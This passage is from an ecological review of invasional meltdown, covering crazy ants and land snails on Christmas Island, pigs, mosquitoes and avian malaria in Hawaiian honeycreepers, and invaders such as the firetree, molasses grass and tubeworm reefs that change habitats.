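In 2003 O'Dowd and colleagues predicted that other invaders would enter the forest faster once the crabs had gone. The giant African land snail, which is native to coastal East Africa, provided a test. Until the supercolonies formed, crabs ate the snails before they could become established in the rainforest. The ants kill crabs but leave the snails alone.

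In *Invasional meltdown* (2011), Green, O'Dowd and colleagues modeled the snail's spread across 750 sites on the island over seven years. They estimated that the snail was 253 times as likely to invade a site if it had a supercolony. The snail was also more likely to reach a site if it already occupied neighboring ones.

The figure of 253 describes a statistical association, and supercolonies could differ from intact forest in other ways that suit snails. The team therefore compared snails in the two types of forest and found that they survived 115 times as long in supercolonies and were 20 times as abundant. The most convincing evidence came from sites where managers had suppressed supercolonies with bait. Crabs returned there, and the snail became far less likely to invade than where supercolonies remained. Other differences between sites would not easily explain why the snail's chances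 fell after managers suppressed the ants.

Losing the crabs could help snails by removing a predator and by leaving more leaf litter, which snails use as food and shelter. Green and colleagues had emphasized the missing predator. In 2016, O'Loughlin and Green's *Habitat augmentation drives secondary invasion* reported an experiment that separated the two effects for the island's other land snails.

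They worked at one site with plenty of crabs and one ghosted site with almost none. Each site had ten groups of four plots, each plot two meters by two meters. Within each group, the plots combined many or few crabs with much or little litter. Because crabs eat litter, the researchers had to add leaves several times a week to plots meant to have plenty of both. They collected these leaves from the forest floor, then dried and sieved them to remove any snails. For plots with little of either, they fenced crabs out and hung a mesh roof to catch falling leaves.

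Over five months they collected 47,625 snails. Snail numbers depended on the amount of litter, whether or not crabs could get into the plots. At the site with crabs, plots with extra litter ended with about four times as many snails as untreated plots. At the ghosted site, plots with little litter ended with about a quarter as many as untreated ones.

This is because nearly all the snails were less than two millimeters long, and crabs seem unable to handle anything so small. When the researchers tethered snails of seven species to plates on the forest floor, crabs took more than half of the individuals from the four largest species and none from the two smallest.

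The 2016 experiment does not overturn the explanation for the giant snail, because that species was absent from both sites. Larger snails of any kind were too rare there for the experiment to reveal much about them. The two studies are consistent if crabs suppress large snails by eating them and small snails by eating the leaf litter they live in. Ricciardi and Simberloff now attribute the giant snail's success to both the loss of crabs and the extra litter, although nobody has run the factorial experiment on that species.

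O'Loughlin and Green describe the increase in small snails as a secondary invasion by a whole community. Thirteen of the 17 species they found were invasive, which supports this description. But more than 60% of the individuals belonged to a single species of uncertain origin, so the invaders' share of the increase depends heavily on where that species came from. The ants let the giant snail into forest that had excluded it, but they only increased the abundance of the small non-native species, which can also live in intact rainforest at lower densities.

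The giant snail itself had little effect on the forest. O'Loughlin and Green (2017), in *The secondary invasion of giant African land snail has little impact*, kept the snails out of some plots for six months and found no significant change in litter or seedlings. Litter was slightly thicker without snails, so a weak effect remains possible. During a wet season of observation, the snails ate almost only dead material. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that they cut short a laboratory trial on fresh leaves because so many of the snails died.

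The ants and scale insects let in the snail, a notorious invader, but the forest processes the team measured hardly changed as a result. This weakens the case that damage accumulates at an accelerating rate. The snail could still matter in other ways, such as by carrying parasites, as it does in Florida.

### A wasp as a test of the mechanism

Managers began poisoning supercolonies in 2001, and in 2002 they tried dropping bait containing the insecticide fipronil from the air (Stork, Kitching and colleagues, 2014, *The impact of aerial baiting for control of the yellow crazy ant*). Baiting works, but ants return from remote parts of the island within a few years. Parks Australia and La Trobe University in Melbourne looked for a more lasting method and decided to attack the ants' food supply.

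The biological control agent was *Tachardiaephagus somervillei*, a Malaysian wasp two millimeters long that lays its eggs inside mature female lac scales and kills them. The lac scale is rare in Southeast Asia, where the wasp and other natural enemies attack it. On Christmas Island the scale had escaped these enemies, an example of enemy release. Neumann, O'Dowd and Green (2018), in *Host specificity of an encyrtid parasitoid*, exposed eight other scale insect species to the wasp in Malaysia, and it attacked none of them. Australia's Department of Agriculture and Water Resources (2015) recommended permitting the release, and the wasp reached the island in December 2016.

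The wasp's release also tests the theory that honeydew sustains the supercolonies. Poisoning the ants shows what happens to scale insects and crabs without them, but not why the ants became so numerous. The wasp harms only the lac scale, so if the theory is right, the ants should decline after the lac scale does, even without poison.

The early steps went as planned. La Trobe University's *Micro-wasps take on crazy-ant colonies* reported after about 18 months that the wasps had survived and spread beyond their release sites. Parks Australia says the number of lac scales on the island has since fallen. The decisive step is reducing the supercolonies, and Parks Australia says it does not know for sure how the wasp is affecting them.

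Supercolonies still existed almost eight years after the wasp arrived. In August 2024, rangers used an uncrewed helicopter to treat 76 hectares of forest known to contain them, after treating more than 56 hectares in 2023 (Parks Australia, 2024). These areas are much smaller than the 2,500 hectares that supercolonies covered in 2001, but the difference doesn't show how far the ants have declined, because the area treated each year also depends on budgets and access.

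Continued baiting makes any decline in the ants hard to interpret, since poison and a shortage of honeydew would both reduce their numbers. A failure to decline would also be hard to interpret. Neumann, O'Dowd and colleagues (2016), in *Diversity, endemism and origins of scale insects on a tropical oceanic island*, identified 28 scale insect species on Christmas Island. Four of them are abundant producers of honeydew, and the wasp attacks only the lac scale. If the other three, all soft scales, multiplied on the trees the lac scale had left, the ants could keep their sugar supply and might not decline even if the theory were right.

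A fair test would follow supercolonies that have the wasp but no bait, along with others that have neither, and measure honeydew from all four species. If the ants stayed dense after the total honeydew supply collapsed, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But ants in unbaited supercolonies would keep killing crabs, which may be why managers have not waited for a clear result.

In November 2026, *Red crabs begin annual march to sea on Australia's Christmas Island*, an AFP report published by Tuoi Tre News, put the red crab population at more than 100 million, up from around 50 million. The park's manager, Chris Chartres, said that work to control the ants had been crucial. This is plausible because Green and colleagues had already found crabs returning to forest after baiting, but the report does not separate the wasp's contribution from the bait's.

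The evidence that the crab population has grown is stronger than the evidence that it has doubled. O'Dowd and colleagues reported that the 10 to 15 million dead crabs were a quarter to a third of the population, which would mean there were only about 30 to 60 million crabs before the killing began. Today's figure would be well above that, but part of the increase may come from better counting. The intact sites of 1998 and 1999 had more than one burrow per square meter, and at that density the island's roughly 100 square kilometers of rainforest would hold over 100 million burrows.

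### How far the case supports meltdown

The Christmas Island case easily meets the weakest definition of invasional meltdown, that one invader helps another, and it fits the stricter definition, that the help is mutual, better than almost any other case. The ants and scale insects together also opened the rainforest to a third invader, the giant snail. The snail is not known to help either insect in return, but most accounts of multispecies meltdown do not require that.

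Ricciardi and Simberloff write that the mutualism sped up the accumulation of invaders and their impacts. The impacts did grow quickly, as supercolonies spread over a quarter of the forest in little more than a decade. The evidence on the number of invaders covers only one step, in which the giant snail spread to new parts of the island and the small snails became more abundant in forest where they could already live. None of these studies recorded how many species people introduced, how many established, or whether the share that established kept rising.

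No one has shown that the snails made the forest easier for another invader to colonize, and the 2017 experiment makes that less likely for the giant snail. The process has also proved reversible on Christmas Island, where removing the ants brought back the crabs and much of the forest's resistance to invasion. Simberloff had written in 2006 that a meltdown might replace native communities "perhaps to the point of no return".

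Introduced plants would be the best place to look for a further step in the meltdown. Crabs eat the seedlings of some of these plants, and O'Dowd and colleagues expected more to invade once the crabs were gone. Repeated surveys of non-native seedlings in supercolonies, ghosted forest and intact forest would show whether new species keep arriving, or whether losing the crabs lets in one group of invaders and then has no further effect.

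## Three introductions behind one disease: mosquitoes, pigs and birds in Hawaiian forests

In Hawaiian forests, several invaders form a chain in which most of the help goes one way, unlike the ants and scale insects of Christmas Island, which help each other. Feral pigs leave hollows that fill with rain. A non-native mosquito breeds in the water and carries a non-native parasite from bird to bird. The parasite causes avian malaria, now a leading threat to the honeycreepers, a group of forest birds that evolved in Hawaii from a single finch-like ancestor.

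According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Saving Kauaʻi Forest Birds*, 39 of the 56 honeycreeper species are extinct. In *Feral Pigs, Introduced Mosquitoes, and the Decline of Hawai'i's Native Birds*, LaPointe (2006) attributes the extinctions of the 1800s mainly to forest loss and introduced predators such as the black rat, but thinks disease contributed to several more in the twentieth century.

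### How the disease arrived and how it spreads

Polynesian settlers brought the first pigs, and European explorers later brought more. The southern house mosquito, *Culex quinquefasciatus*, arrived in 1826, presumably in the water casks of a ship from Mexico. It had spread across the islands by the late 1800s, according to *Transcriptional response of individual Hawaiian Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes*. The parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, most likely came last, inside game birds and cage birds imported in the first half of the twentieth century. Researchers confirmed only in the 1950s that it was killing native birds.

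A mosquito picks up the parasite by biting an infected bird. The parasite develops in the mosquito's gut, spreads to its salivary glands and enters the next bird the mosquito bites. It destroys the bird's red blood cells. Sick birds stop feeding and probably die of hunger, cold or predation. Survivors become immune to further infection, but they carry the parasite for life and can pass it on.

Hawaiian birds evolved without mosquitoes, and infection experiments show that this left them vulnerable to the disease. In a 1995 study, Atkinson and colleagues let infected mosquitoes bite captive ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper. All the birds bitten several times died, as did 90% of those bitten only once. Nutmeg mannikins, finches introduced from Asia, did not become infected. In a later experiment, the disease killed 65% of Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, a hardier honeycreeper. Death rates in the wild could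 be higher or lower, since captivity protects birds from predators and bad weather but also stresses them.

### Why cool forest was a refuge

Van Riper and colleagues concluded from a 1986 study on Mauna Loa, a volcano on the island of Hawaii, that malaria did the most harm at middle elevations, where mosquitoes and native birds overlapped most. Few susceptible birds remained lower down, and few mosquitoes lived higher up. LaPointe describes the same gradient. In the lowlands, mosquitoes are present and transmit malaria all year. At about 900 to 1,200 meters, mosquito numbers and malaria outbreaks both peak in late summer. Above 1,800 meters, mosquitoes are scarce and short-lived and do not appear to transmit the disease.

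Cold slows the development of both the mosquito and the parasite. Larvae that mature within a week in good conditions can take months in poor ones. LaPointe, Goff and Atkinson found in 2010 that the parasite cannot develop inside a mosquito below about 13 °C. Even well above that limit, many mosquitoes die before they become infectious.

Seidl, Parise and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship*. They fed 820 mosquitoes on infected canaries, kept them at four temperatures and checked whether the parasite had spread beyond the gut. It had spread in 39% of mosquitoes after 8 days at 28 °C, but took 18 days to reach 29% at 20 °C. These mosquitoes live about ten days on average in the field. If a constant share of them dies each day, 45% survive for 8 days but only 17% for 18. Multiplying the two percentages gives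 18 infectious mosquitoes for every 100 that bit an infected bird at 28 °C, and 5 at 20 °C. The true gap would differ if temperature also changes how long mosquitoes live.

The refuge has no sharp boundary. Seidl and colleagues found the parasite at 63 of the 64 sites where they sampled more than eight birds, including many above 1,700 meters. Mosquitoes may not have been transmitting it at every site, because a bird infected lower down can fly uphill.

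Warming lets mosquitoes and the parasite spread upslope. A failed rescue on Maui showed they had already reached forest that people considered safe. In 2019, conservationists moved kiwikiu, a rare honeycreeper, to a restored reserve at Nakula. Within weeks the birds fell ill or disappeared, and examination of the dead birds confirmed malaria (Doucette, 2026, *Holding the Mosquito Line*).

Kauaʻi has even less high ground for birds to retreat to, since its highest peak is just under 1,600 meters. Hite, Crampton and Paxton studied the ʻakikiki, a small gray honeycreeper found only there, using records from 2015 to 2022. According to Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026), nesting success stayed fairly stable while adult survival fell sharply and malaria infections increased. This evidence comes from timing rather than an experiment, but it counts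 against rats as the main cause, because rats raid nests and should have reduced nesting success too.

### How much the pigs add

Feral pigs knock over native tree ferns, tear them open and eat the starchy core. The trough they leave fills with rainwater, and less than a liter of this water can hold several hundred mosquito larvae. Little other water stays on the surface of Mauna Loa's young volcanic ground. Surveys of eight sites on three islands found that tree fern cavities were the most common larval habitat below 1,800 meters and the most likely to contain larvae.

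*Modeling Future Conservation of Hawaiian Honeycreepers by Mosquito Management* (Hobbelen, Samuel and colleagues, 2012) compared two sites with pigs to two where managers had eradicated them. "Cavities" here include rock holes, artificial containers and hollowed tree ferns.

| Site | Elevation | Average temperature | Pigs | Cavities per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiakea | 885 m | 17.2 °C | Present | 2,751 |
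| Cooper | 1,024 m | 17.1 °C | Present | 3,733 |
| Crater | 1,177 m | 17.4 °C | Eradicated | 432 |
| Puʻu | 1,247 m | 16.1 °C | Eradicated | 118 |

The sites with pigs had on average about twelve times as many cavities as the sites without, and pigs had made all the cavities at the sites where they lived. Hobbelen and colleagues say that pigs created 82% of the larval habitat across the four sites, though their counts imply 92%. Four sites are a small sample, and those without pigs are at higher elevations. But the researchers found no tree fern cavities where pigs were gone, so the difference is hard to explain without pigs.

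The evidence that pigs increase bird deaths is weaker. In a computer model of the disease, honeycreepers hardly recovered until at least 80% of the larval habitat was gone and fewer than about 300 infectious mosquitoes remained per square kilometer. Above that density, most surviving birds have already had malaria, so a moderate cut in mosquitoes saves few birds. The number of cavities increases roughly in proportion to the number of pigs, so halving the pigs would help the birds very little.

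Some ʻiʻiwi still live in mid-elevation forest without pigs, such as Puʻu, and Hobbelen and colleagues take this as support for removing pigs elsewhere. But Puʻu is also the coolest of the four sites. In 2006 LaPointe listed the effect of pig control on avian disease as a question for future research. A good test would be to remove pigs from some forests in a similar group, then compare infection and survival in the birds across the group. The forests would have to be large, because mosquitoes can fly in from up to three kilometers away.

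The pigs' contribution also depends on what other water is available. *Environmental and geographical factors influence the occurrence and abundance*, a survey of mosquitoes at different elevations, found the most mosquitoes at a site where managers controlled pigs but mosquitoes could breed in water tanks and other containers. At a historic ranch on the island of Hawaii, mosquito larvae lived mainly in horse troughs, and treating or removing artificial water sources reduced mosquitoes. On Kauaʻi, mosquitoes breed in the pools of the Alakaʻi swamp.

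Pig wallows are a less certain breeding site for mosquitoes than tree ferns. The Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Feral ungulates* lists wallows as breeding habitat, but LaPointe reports that larvae are seldom found in ground pools in Hawaiian forests. Pigs therefore probably contribute most to mosquito breeding where tree ferns are common and the ground drains quickly, and less where streams, swamps or buildings already provide still water.

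### Which birds infect the mosquitoes

Using 4,218 blood samples from 34 species of wild birds, Seidl and colleagues estimated that 24.4% of mosquitoes feeding on a native bird would develop an infection that spread beyond the gut, compared with 20.2% of those feeding on an introduced bird. The difference was small even though native birds carried about eight times as many parasites on average, because, as the canary experiment showed, the number of parasites in a bird's blood has little effect on whether a mosquito becomes infected. Biologists had suspected that native birds were the main source of infection because they seemed to carry more parasites than the few introduced species that had been studied.

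The gap is small because infectiousness rises slowly with the number of parasites. At 24 °C, a 100,000-fold increase in parasites raised the share of mosquitoes with spreading infections only from 18% to 44% ten days after feeding.

The team's estimates of how often mosquitoes bite each species varied much more. The house finch, an introduced bird, made up 3.2% of the birds at the nine sites where the researchers counted it, but accounted for an estimated 30% of transmission there. The warbling white-eye, also introduced, made up 34% of the birds across all 11 survey sites but contributed about 9% of transmission. Two native honeycreepers, the ʻapapane and the Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, were the most important hosts at five sites where house finches were absent or rare. Overall, native and introduced species did not differ significantly in their contributions.

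The team estimated these shares by inferring bites from how many birds of each species were infected, not by identifying the blood inside wild mosquitoes. This assumes that all species are equally easy to infect, but the mannikins in the 1995 experiment suggest that they are not. The team's simulations indicated that the method is about as accurate as measuring bites directly, but the house finch's role still needs a direct check.

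Either native or introduced birds can keep malaria going without the other. Transmission continues where all the birds are introduced, and native birds that survive infection can infect mosquitoes for years. Seidl and colleagues estimated that in the ʻapapane and the ʻamakihi, the long, mild phase of infection produces roughly 9 to 14 times as many infectious mosquitoes as the short, severe phase. Introduced birds probably matter most in two ways. They most likely brought the parasite to Hawaii, and they maintain it in places that native birds have abandoned, which makes it harder for native birds to return.

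Some lowland ʻamakihi, a native bird, tolerate malaria and can still carry it, so removing every introduced bird would not end transmission. Hobbelen and colleagues modeled what would happen if these ʻamakihi became established at Crater, where there were relatively few infectious mosquitoes. In their model, more ʻamakihi survived as carriers, the number of infectious mosquitoes quadrupled, and the number of ʻiʻiwi fell by 22%.

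### Who gains from the chain

The pigs help the mosquito and get no known benefit in return, so this link is a commensalism (+/0). Their help is facultative, because the mosquito also breeds around towns and farms. The mosquito's help to the parasite is obligate, because the parasite cannot pass between birds without a mosquito. The parasite is not known to benefit the mosquito and does not benefit the pigs. This is facilitation through disease, in which each invader improves conditions for the next and native birds suffer most of the damage.

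The joint impact of the mosquito and the parasite is synergistic in the strict sense. Mosquitoes cannot cause malaria without the parasite, and the parasite would have died out with the imported birds that carried it if there had been no mosquitoes to spread it. The case for synergy is clearer here than on Christmas Island, where nobody measured the separate impacts. It is weaker for pigs, because malaria also spreads where they are absent.

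The chain would count towards meltdown in the strong sense only if it let in further invaders that in turn helped others. The mosquito partly meets the first condition. LaPointe writes that avian pox, a viral disease, could not have spread so widely without mosquitoes either. He also warns that if West Nile virus reached Hawaii, the mosquitoes and birds already there would ensure that it became established quickly. But pox may have arrived with migrating birds rather than with people, and the warning about West Nile virus is a forecast. Nothing suggests that either disease would bring in more mosquitoes.

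Malaria might also help introduced birds by killing their native competitors. On Kauaʻi, introduced birds' share of the bird community rose from 34% in 2000 to 59% in 2023, according to the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Community, Culture, and Conservation in Action* (2026). But that share would rise as native birds died even if no introduced bird benefited. To show facilitation, researchers would need to find that introduced birds' numbers grew more where malaria had removed native birds than in similar forest where it had not.

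The evidence that pigs help other invaders is stronger for plants than for disease. Pigs eat the fruit of strawberry guava and *Clidemia*, two invasive plants, and spread the seeds through the forest in their droppings. A study quoted by Island Conservation (2026) suggests that pigs thrived in these forests only after people introduced earthworms and plants with fleshy fruit. If so, pigs and some of the plants may help each other, which would be a mutualism. However, this conclusion relies on a reconstruction of history, and the mutualism would not involve the parasite.

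### Breaking the chain with male mosquitoes

Since 2023, conservationists have tried to control the disease by suppressing mosquitoes with the incompatible insect technique. They release males carrying a different strain of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside many insects, from the one in wild females. When these males mate with wild females, the eggs do not hatch. In *Transinfection of Wolbachia wAlbB into Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes*, Kilpatrick, Seidl and colleagues (2024) replaced the mosquitoes' usual strain with one from the Asian tiger mosquito and confirmed that the resulting mosquitoes were incompatible with wild ones from Oʻahu and Maui. The new strain did not change the mosquitoes' ability to carry malaria, but males do not bite, so releasing them does not spread the disease.

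Releases over Maui began in November 2023. Helicopters fly twice a week over about 3,000 acres, or 12 square kilometers, and drop paper pods that each hold about a thousand male mosquitoes. Drones now supplement the helicopters. The project released more than 25 million males in its first year. Releases on Kauaʻi began in February 2025 and also cover 3,000 acres, using half a million males flown in from California each week, according to the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Releasing Mosquitoes to Help Kaua‘i’s Forest Birds*.

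The Maui project aims for ten released males to every wild one. If both kinds were equally successful at mating, only one mating in eleven would produce offspring, a reduction of 91%. The mosquito population is likely to fall by less than that, because released males may compete less well, females that have already mated can fly in from outside, and larvae may survive better when fewer of them share the water. Doucette says the releases would have to continue indefinitely because mosquitoes would keep flying in.

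The releases may be a better test of the chain than pig removal, because they target the one animal the parasite must pass through. If mosquitoes became scarce and adult birds still died at the old rate, malaria could not be the main cause of death. The Maui team compares treated forest with similar untreated forest by trapping adult mosquitoes, counting larvae and checking whether eggs hatch. On Kauaʻi, crews also spray a bacterium that kills mosquito larvae, covering about 2,000 acres by the end of 2025. Using both methods makes it harder to tell which one works, but researchers can still test whether fewer mosquitoes mean fewer dead birds.

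So far the evidence of success is thin. The Maui Forest Bird Recovery Project's *2025 Springtime Newsletter* (2025) reported that suppression was "going well". Doucette says traps are catching fewer wild females, but gives no figures. The effort has received more than $49 million in federal money and $2.4 million from the state. Even so, *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026) describes the way forward as "less clear" after three years than at the hopeful start.

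The birds' response will take longer to measure, because species such as the kiwikiu breed slowly. According to *A monitoring framework to assess forest bird population response* (2025), the rarest species may be too scarce to monitor for an effect, so most of the evidence will have to come from more common birds.

The releases on Kauaʻi came too late for the ʻakikiki. Observers last saw one in the wild, a bird nicknamed Pakele, on August 29, 2025, and scientists now think the species is extinct in the wild. Zoos and breeding centers held 31 ʻakikiki in September 2026. Only a few ʻakekeʻe, a honeycreeper with a crossed bill, remained in the wild in October. Maui Now also put the populations of the ʻanianiau and the Kauaʻi ʻamakihi at fewer than 500 birds. Surveys in 2023 had estimated about 3,800 ʻanianiau, with a plausible range of 2,300 to 5,600. If the two figures are comparable, the ʻanianiau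 lost more than three-quarters of its population in three years.

The Kauaʻi releases cover only part of the birds' range and started when several species were already collapsing, so these losses do not show that suppressing mosquitoes fails to protect birds. Schneck (2026) reports in *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria* that conservationists are now searching for the island's last honeycreepers and considering moving them to islands with higher forests. The kiwikiu's fate at Nakula suggests they should measure mosquitoes and infection at any new site before moving the birds.

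## Invaders that change the habitat for later invaders

A feral pig acts as an ecosystem engineer when it hollows out a Hawaiian tree fern, because mosquitoes can breed in the hollow long after the pig has gone. An invasive ecosystem engineer can help many later invaders at once, including species it never meets.

An ecosystem engineer can also be a keystone facilitator, a species that provides a disproportionate share of the help other invaders receive. Zebra and quagga mussels in the North American Great Lakes are both. But an engineer might help only native species, and an invader can help others without building anything, as the crazy ants of Christmas Island did by killing crabs.

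Disturbing a habitat also differs from changing it, because a disturbance is a discrete event that damages, kills or removes living things, and its effect fades as they grow back. On St. Catherine's Island, off the coast of Georgia, feral hogs dig up the tubers of yellow nutsedge, an invasive plant. Oldfield and Evans (2016), in *Twelve years of repeated wild hog activity promotes population maintenance*, compared dug-up patches with undisturbed patches beside them. The undisturbed patches never had more than two nutsedge stems per tenth of a square meter, while the dug-up patches sometimes had more than eight and had 39% less live cover of native plants. The nutsedge thinned out over the years after each digging and recovered when the hogs came back, about every five years.

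Hogs choose places with many tubers, so the dug patches may have had more nutsedge to begin with, but that would not explain why the stems multiplied after each digging. The hogs do seem to help the nutsedge, but only by repeatedly disturbing the ground. An invader's changes to the habitat can also last after it is gone, as they do in soil where pines have been felled.

### The firetree and soil nitrogen

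Young volcanic soil in Hawaii contains most of the nutrients that plants need but very little nitrogen. The firetree, *Morella faya* (formerly *Myrica faya*), is a small evergreen from the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands. Bacteria in its roots take nitrogen from the air. In *Biological Invasion by Myrica Faya in Hawai'i*, Vitousek and Walker (1989) measured how much nitrogen the tree added to sites in Hawaii Volcanoes National Park. A dense stand added 18 kilograms per hectare each year, while all native sources together added 0.2 kilograms and rain added less than 4. The firetree had therefore increased the nitrogen supply at least fivefold. Tests on soil, decaying leaves and other plants showed that the nitrogen became available to other species.

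Portuguese immigrants brought the firetree to Hawaii in the late 1800s, and foresters planted it widely in the 1920s and 1930s. It appeared in otherwise undisturbed parts of the park in 1961. Workers removed 92,000 trees between 1973 and 1977, but the firetree still spread from about 6 square kilometers of the park in 1977 to 122 in 1985.

Both introduced and native species helped firetree spread. The warbling white-eye, an introduced bird, was the most frequent visitor to fruiting firetrees. Birds drop the seeds beneath the native ʻōhiʻa trees where they perch. Seed traps there caught between 6 and 60 firetree seeds per square meter each year, while traps in the open caught none. Planted seeds also grew better under ʻōhiʻa than in the open.

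Vitousek and Walker showed that the firetree changes the soil, but not that the change lets in more invaders. Ricciardi and Simberloff cite evidence that its leaf litter increases the number of non-native earthworms and that the tree increases the population of an invasive leafhopper. The evidence on plants is less clear. Insects began killing firetrees in the park in the late 1980s, and *Understory Succession Following a Dieback of Myrica faya* (Adler, D'Antonio and Tunison, 1998) compared the plants under live and dead trees. Introduced grasses covered 2.3% of the ground under live trees and 14.1% under dead ones. Native shrubs and herbs also increased, from 4.8% to 15.2%, mostly because of a single sedge.

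Both groups therefore gained similar amounts of ground, although the grasses increased sixfold and the natives threefold. The grasses also produced many young plants under dead trees, while native shrubs failed to establish from seed. But the results do not support nitrogen as the cause. Under dead trees, introduced grasses covered less ground where the soil had more nitrogen, possibly because the firetrees there had cast deeper shade. Soil nitrogen was the same under live and dead trees, so the comparison mainly shows what happens when a firetree stops shading the ground. To test the effect of nitrogen, researchers would also need to study similar ground where firetrees had never grown.

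Hughes and Denslow (2005), in *Invasion by a N2-fixing tree alters function and structure*, made that kind of comparison for another nitrogen-fixing tree, *Falcataria moluccana*. They compared one invaded and one native stand of lowland Hawaiian forest on each of three lava flows, aged 48, 213 and about 300 years. Their index of available soil nitrogen was 17 to 121 times higher in the invaded stands. Non-native species made up 82% to 91% of the stems in the invaded stands and almost none in the native stands. Strawberry guava, which pigs also spread, accounted for much of the increase in non-native stems.

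The non-native share overstates the help to other invaders because it includes *Falcataria* itself, but the increase in guava is a separate effect. The stands were probably similar before the invasion, because the researchers chose them using old aerial photographs and dead ʻōhiʻa trunks showed that the invaded stands had once resembled their neighbors. The study cannot show how much of the guava's increase came from nitrogen and how much from the death of the ʻōhiʻa.

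### Earthworms, barberry and buckthorn

European earthworms also change the soil in North American forests. Ricciardi and Simberloff cite Nuzzo and colleagues (2009) as an example of earthworms raising soil nitrogen and so helping Japanese barberry, a thorny shrub, to invade. According to AgWeb's *Those Ornery Aphids*, earthworms also help European buckthorn, which grows best on ground without leaf litter, by clearing the litter away.

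In urban woodlands of the Midwest, non-native earthworms and shrubs appear to promote each other by changing the woodland. But people spread both, the shrubs as garden plants and the worms in soil, so finding them together is weak evidence that either helps the other. A stronger test would be to sow the shrubs in plots with and without worms, and add leaf litter to some of the plots with worms. If the shrubs did worse where litter was added, the loss of litter would partly explain how worms help them.

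### A grass that burns and grows back

An invader that makes fires larger and more frequent changes the living conditions for every other plant. This happened in the dry woodlands of Kīlauea, a volcano in the same Hawaiian park. Introduced bunch grasses spread there in the 1960s and 1970s and provided fuel among the native shrubs. Fires in 1970 and 1987 killed many native plants. Molasses grass (*Melinis minutiflora*), an African species, then formed a thick mat over the burned ground and kept native seedlings from growing.

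In this grass and fire cycle, grass fuels the fire and the fire clears the ground for more grass. One invader also helped another, since the bunch grasses helped fuel the fires and molasses grass gained the most from them. Seven or eight years after the second fire, plants on the burned ground produced about 65% less new growth above ground each year than those in unburned woodland.

The introduced grasses also benefited from their effect on the soil. Plants cannot use most of the nitrogen in dead matter until microbes convert it into simpler forms, a process called nitrogen mineralization. In the 1990s, researchers found that the grasses had increased the rate of mineralization two- to fourfold. The extra usable nitrogen helped the grasses because a shortage of it was limiting their growth.

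Fire can let in other invaders too. In *Interactive influences of wildfire and nonnative species on plant community succession*, Ainsworth (2007) studied burned Hawaiian forests where native plants had dominated. In two types of forest, non-native species became increasingly common after the fire. Two years later, the burned sites had more plant species than the unburned ones, and a larger share of those species were non-native.

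### How the firetree followed the grass

When Stephanie Yelenik and Carla D'Antonio returned to the Kīlauea sites about 17 years after the first measurements, the molasses grass was dying back. They reported in *Self-reinforcing impacts of plant invasions change over time* (2013) that nitrogen mineralization had fallen to its level before the invasion, so the grass had lost the advantage it had created for itself.

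The researchers had measured mineralization only in two short periods, so a difference in rainfall between them could have produced the same result. *Impacts of Plant Invasions Lessen Over Time* (Cohen, 2013) reports that rainfall was similar in both periods, and that soil kept at constant moisture in the laboratory showed much the same pattern as the recent field measurements.

They also planted seedlings of seven native and non-native woody species. They fertilized some to imitate the early, nitrogen-rich stage of the invasion, and cut back competing grass around others to imitate the later stage. Five species grew and survived better with either treatment. The other two, the firetree and the native koa, fix their own nitrogen and did much better under the later conditions. The firetree did especially well because it grows faster. Birds were also bringing its seeds to the sites, whereas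 koa was scarce in the area and spreads slowly.

D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack (2017), in *Ecosystem vs. community recovery 25 years after grass invasions and fire*, found that the firetree's share of annual plant growth on the burned ground rose from zero in the 1990s to 63% by 2012. Total growth had returned to the level of unburned woodland, but native plants had not recovered. Native shrubs produced about 20 times as much new growth in the unburned woodland as on the burned ground.

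Ricciardi and Simberloff offer this history as a possible example of punctuated meltdown. Grass and fire drove the first burst, the grass then remained dominant for two decades, and the firetree invaded as the grass weakened. There is good evidence that the grass's advantage faded and that native species did not benefit much, but it is less clear that the grass helped the firetree invade.

The firetree had become about as dense in the unburned woodland as on the burned ground, so it did not need the grass or the fires to invade. But it grew faster on the burned ground, where its trunks thickened by 17.4% a year, compared with 11.9% in the woodland. The timing of its arrival is also ambiguous, because the firetree was spreading quickly through the whole park, perhaps partly because birds had begun to bring in its seeds.

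There is little sign that the number of invaders was growing. *Long term impacts of invasive grasses and subsequent fire* (D'Antonio, Hughes and Tunison, 2011) found "limited evidence" of meltdown at these sites, since few non-native species had joined the molasses grass. The firetree was then just moving in. It did not fully replace the grass. In 2017, D'Antonio and colleagues described the burned land as a savanna dominated by both species.

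The next stage could provide a better test, because Adler and colleagues made a prediction about it in 1998. They warned that introduced grasses would replace dying firetrees and might greatly increase the risk of fire. If that happened at Kīlauea, the firetree would have made the habitat more suitable for the grass, and the cycle could start again, though a repeating cycle alone would not be a meltdown in the strong sense.

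### Beaver ponds and tubeworm reefs

An invader that changes the habitat can also give other invaders somewhere to live. Beavers, muskrats and mink, all North American mammals, have invaded an island in southern Chile. Beavers dam streams and turn forest into ponds, muskrats can live in the ponds, and mink can eat the muskrats. Crego and colleagues (2016) asked whether the three species formed a "synergistic trio". Ricciardi and Simberloff report that the three have strongly affected the island's native birds and small rodents.

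The case depends on dams helping muskrats and on muskrats helping mink. To test the first link, researchers would compare muskrat numbers on dammed and undammed streams, or before and after removing dams. To test the second, they would need to show that mink become more numerous where there are muskrats to eat. Finding muskrats in a mink's diet is not enough, because the mink might otherwise live on fish or birds. Synergy would be even harder to show than either link.

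The evidence is more detailed for *Ficopomatus enigmaticus*, a worm that builds reefs out of hard tubes. Biologists first recorded it in 1994 in Elkhorn Slough, a muddy estuary in California, where it probably arrived on ships' hulls. Heiman, Vidargas and Micheli (2008), in *Non-native habitat as home for non-native species*, compared the animals on its reefs with those on reefs of native oysters. The tubeworm reefs held more animals, mainly non-native species such as amphipods, which are small crustaceans. The mix of native species varied by site but not by kind of reef, whereas the mix of non-native species varied by kind of reef but not by site.

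Non-native species may benefit from the tubeworm reefs because many of them need hard surfaces. Ships' hulls and oyster shipments tend to carry such species, and a muddy estuary has few places for them to settle. But oyster reefs are hard too, so hardness cannot be the whole explanation. Animals that feed on decaying matter were especially common on the tubeworm reefs, possibly because the reefs collect more food for them.

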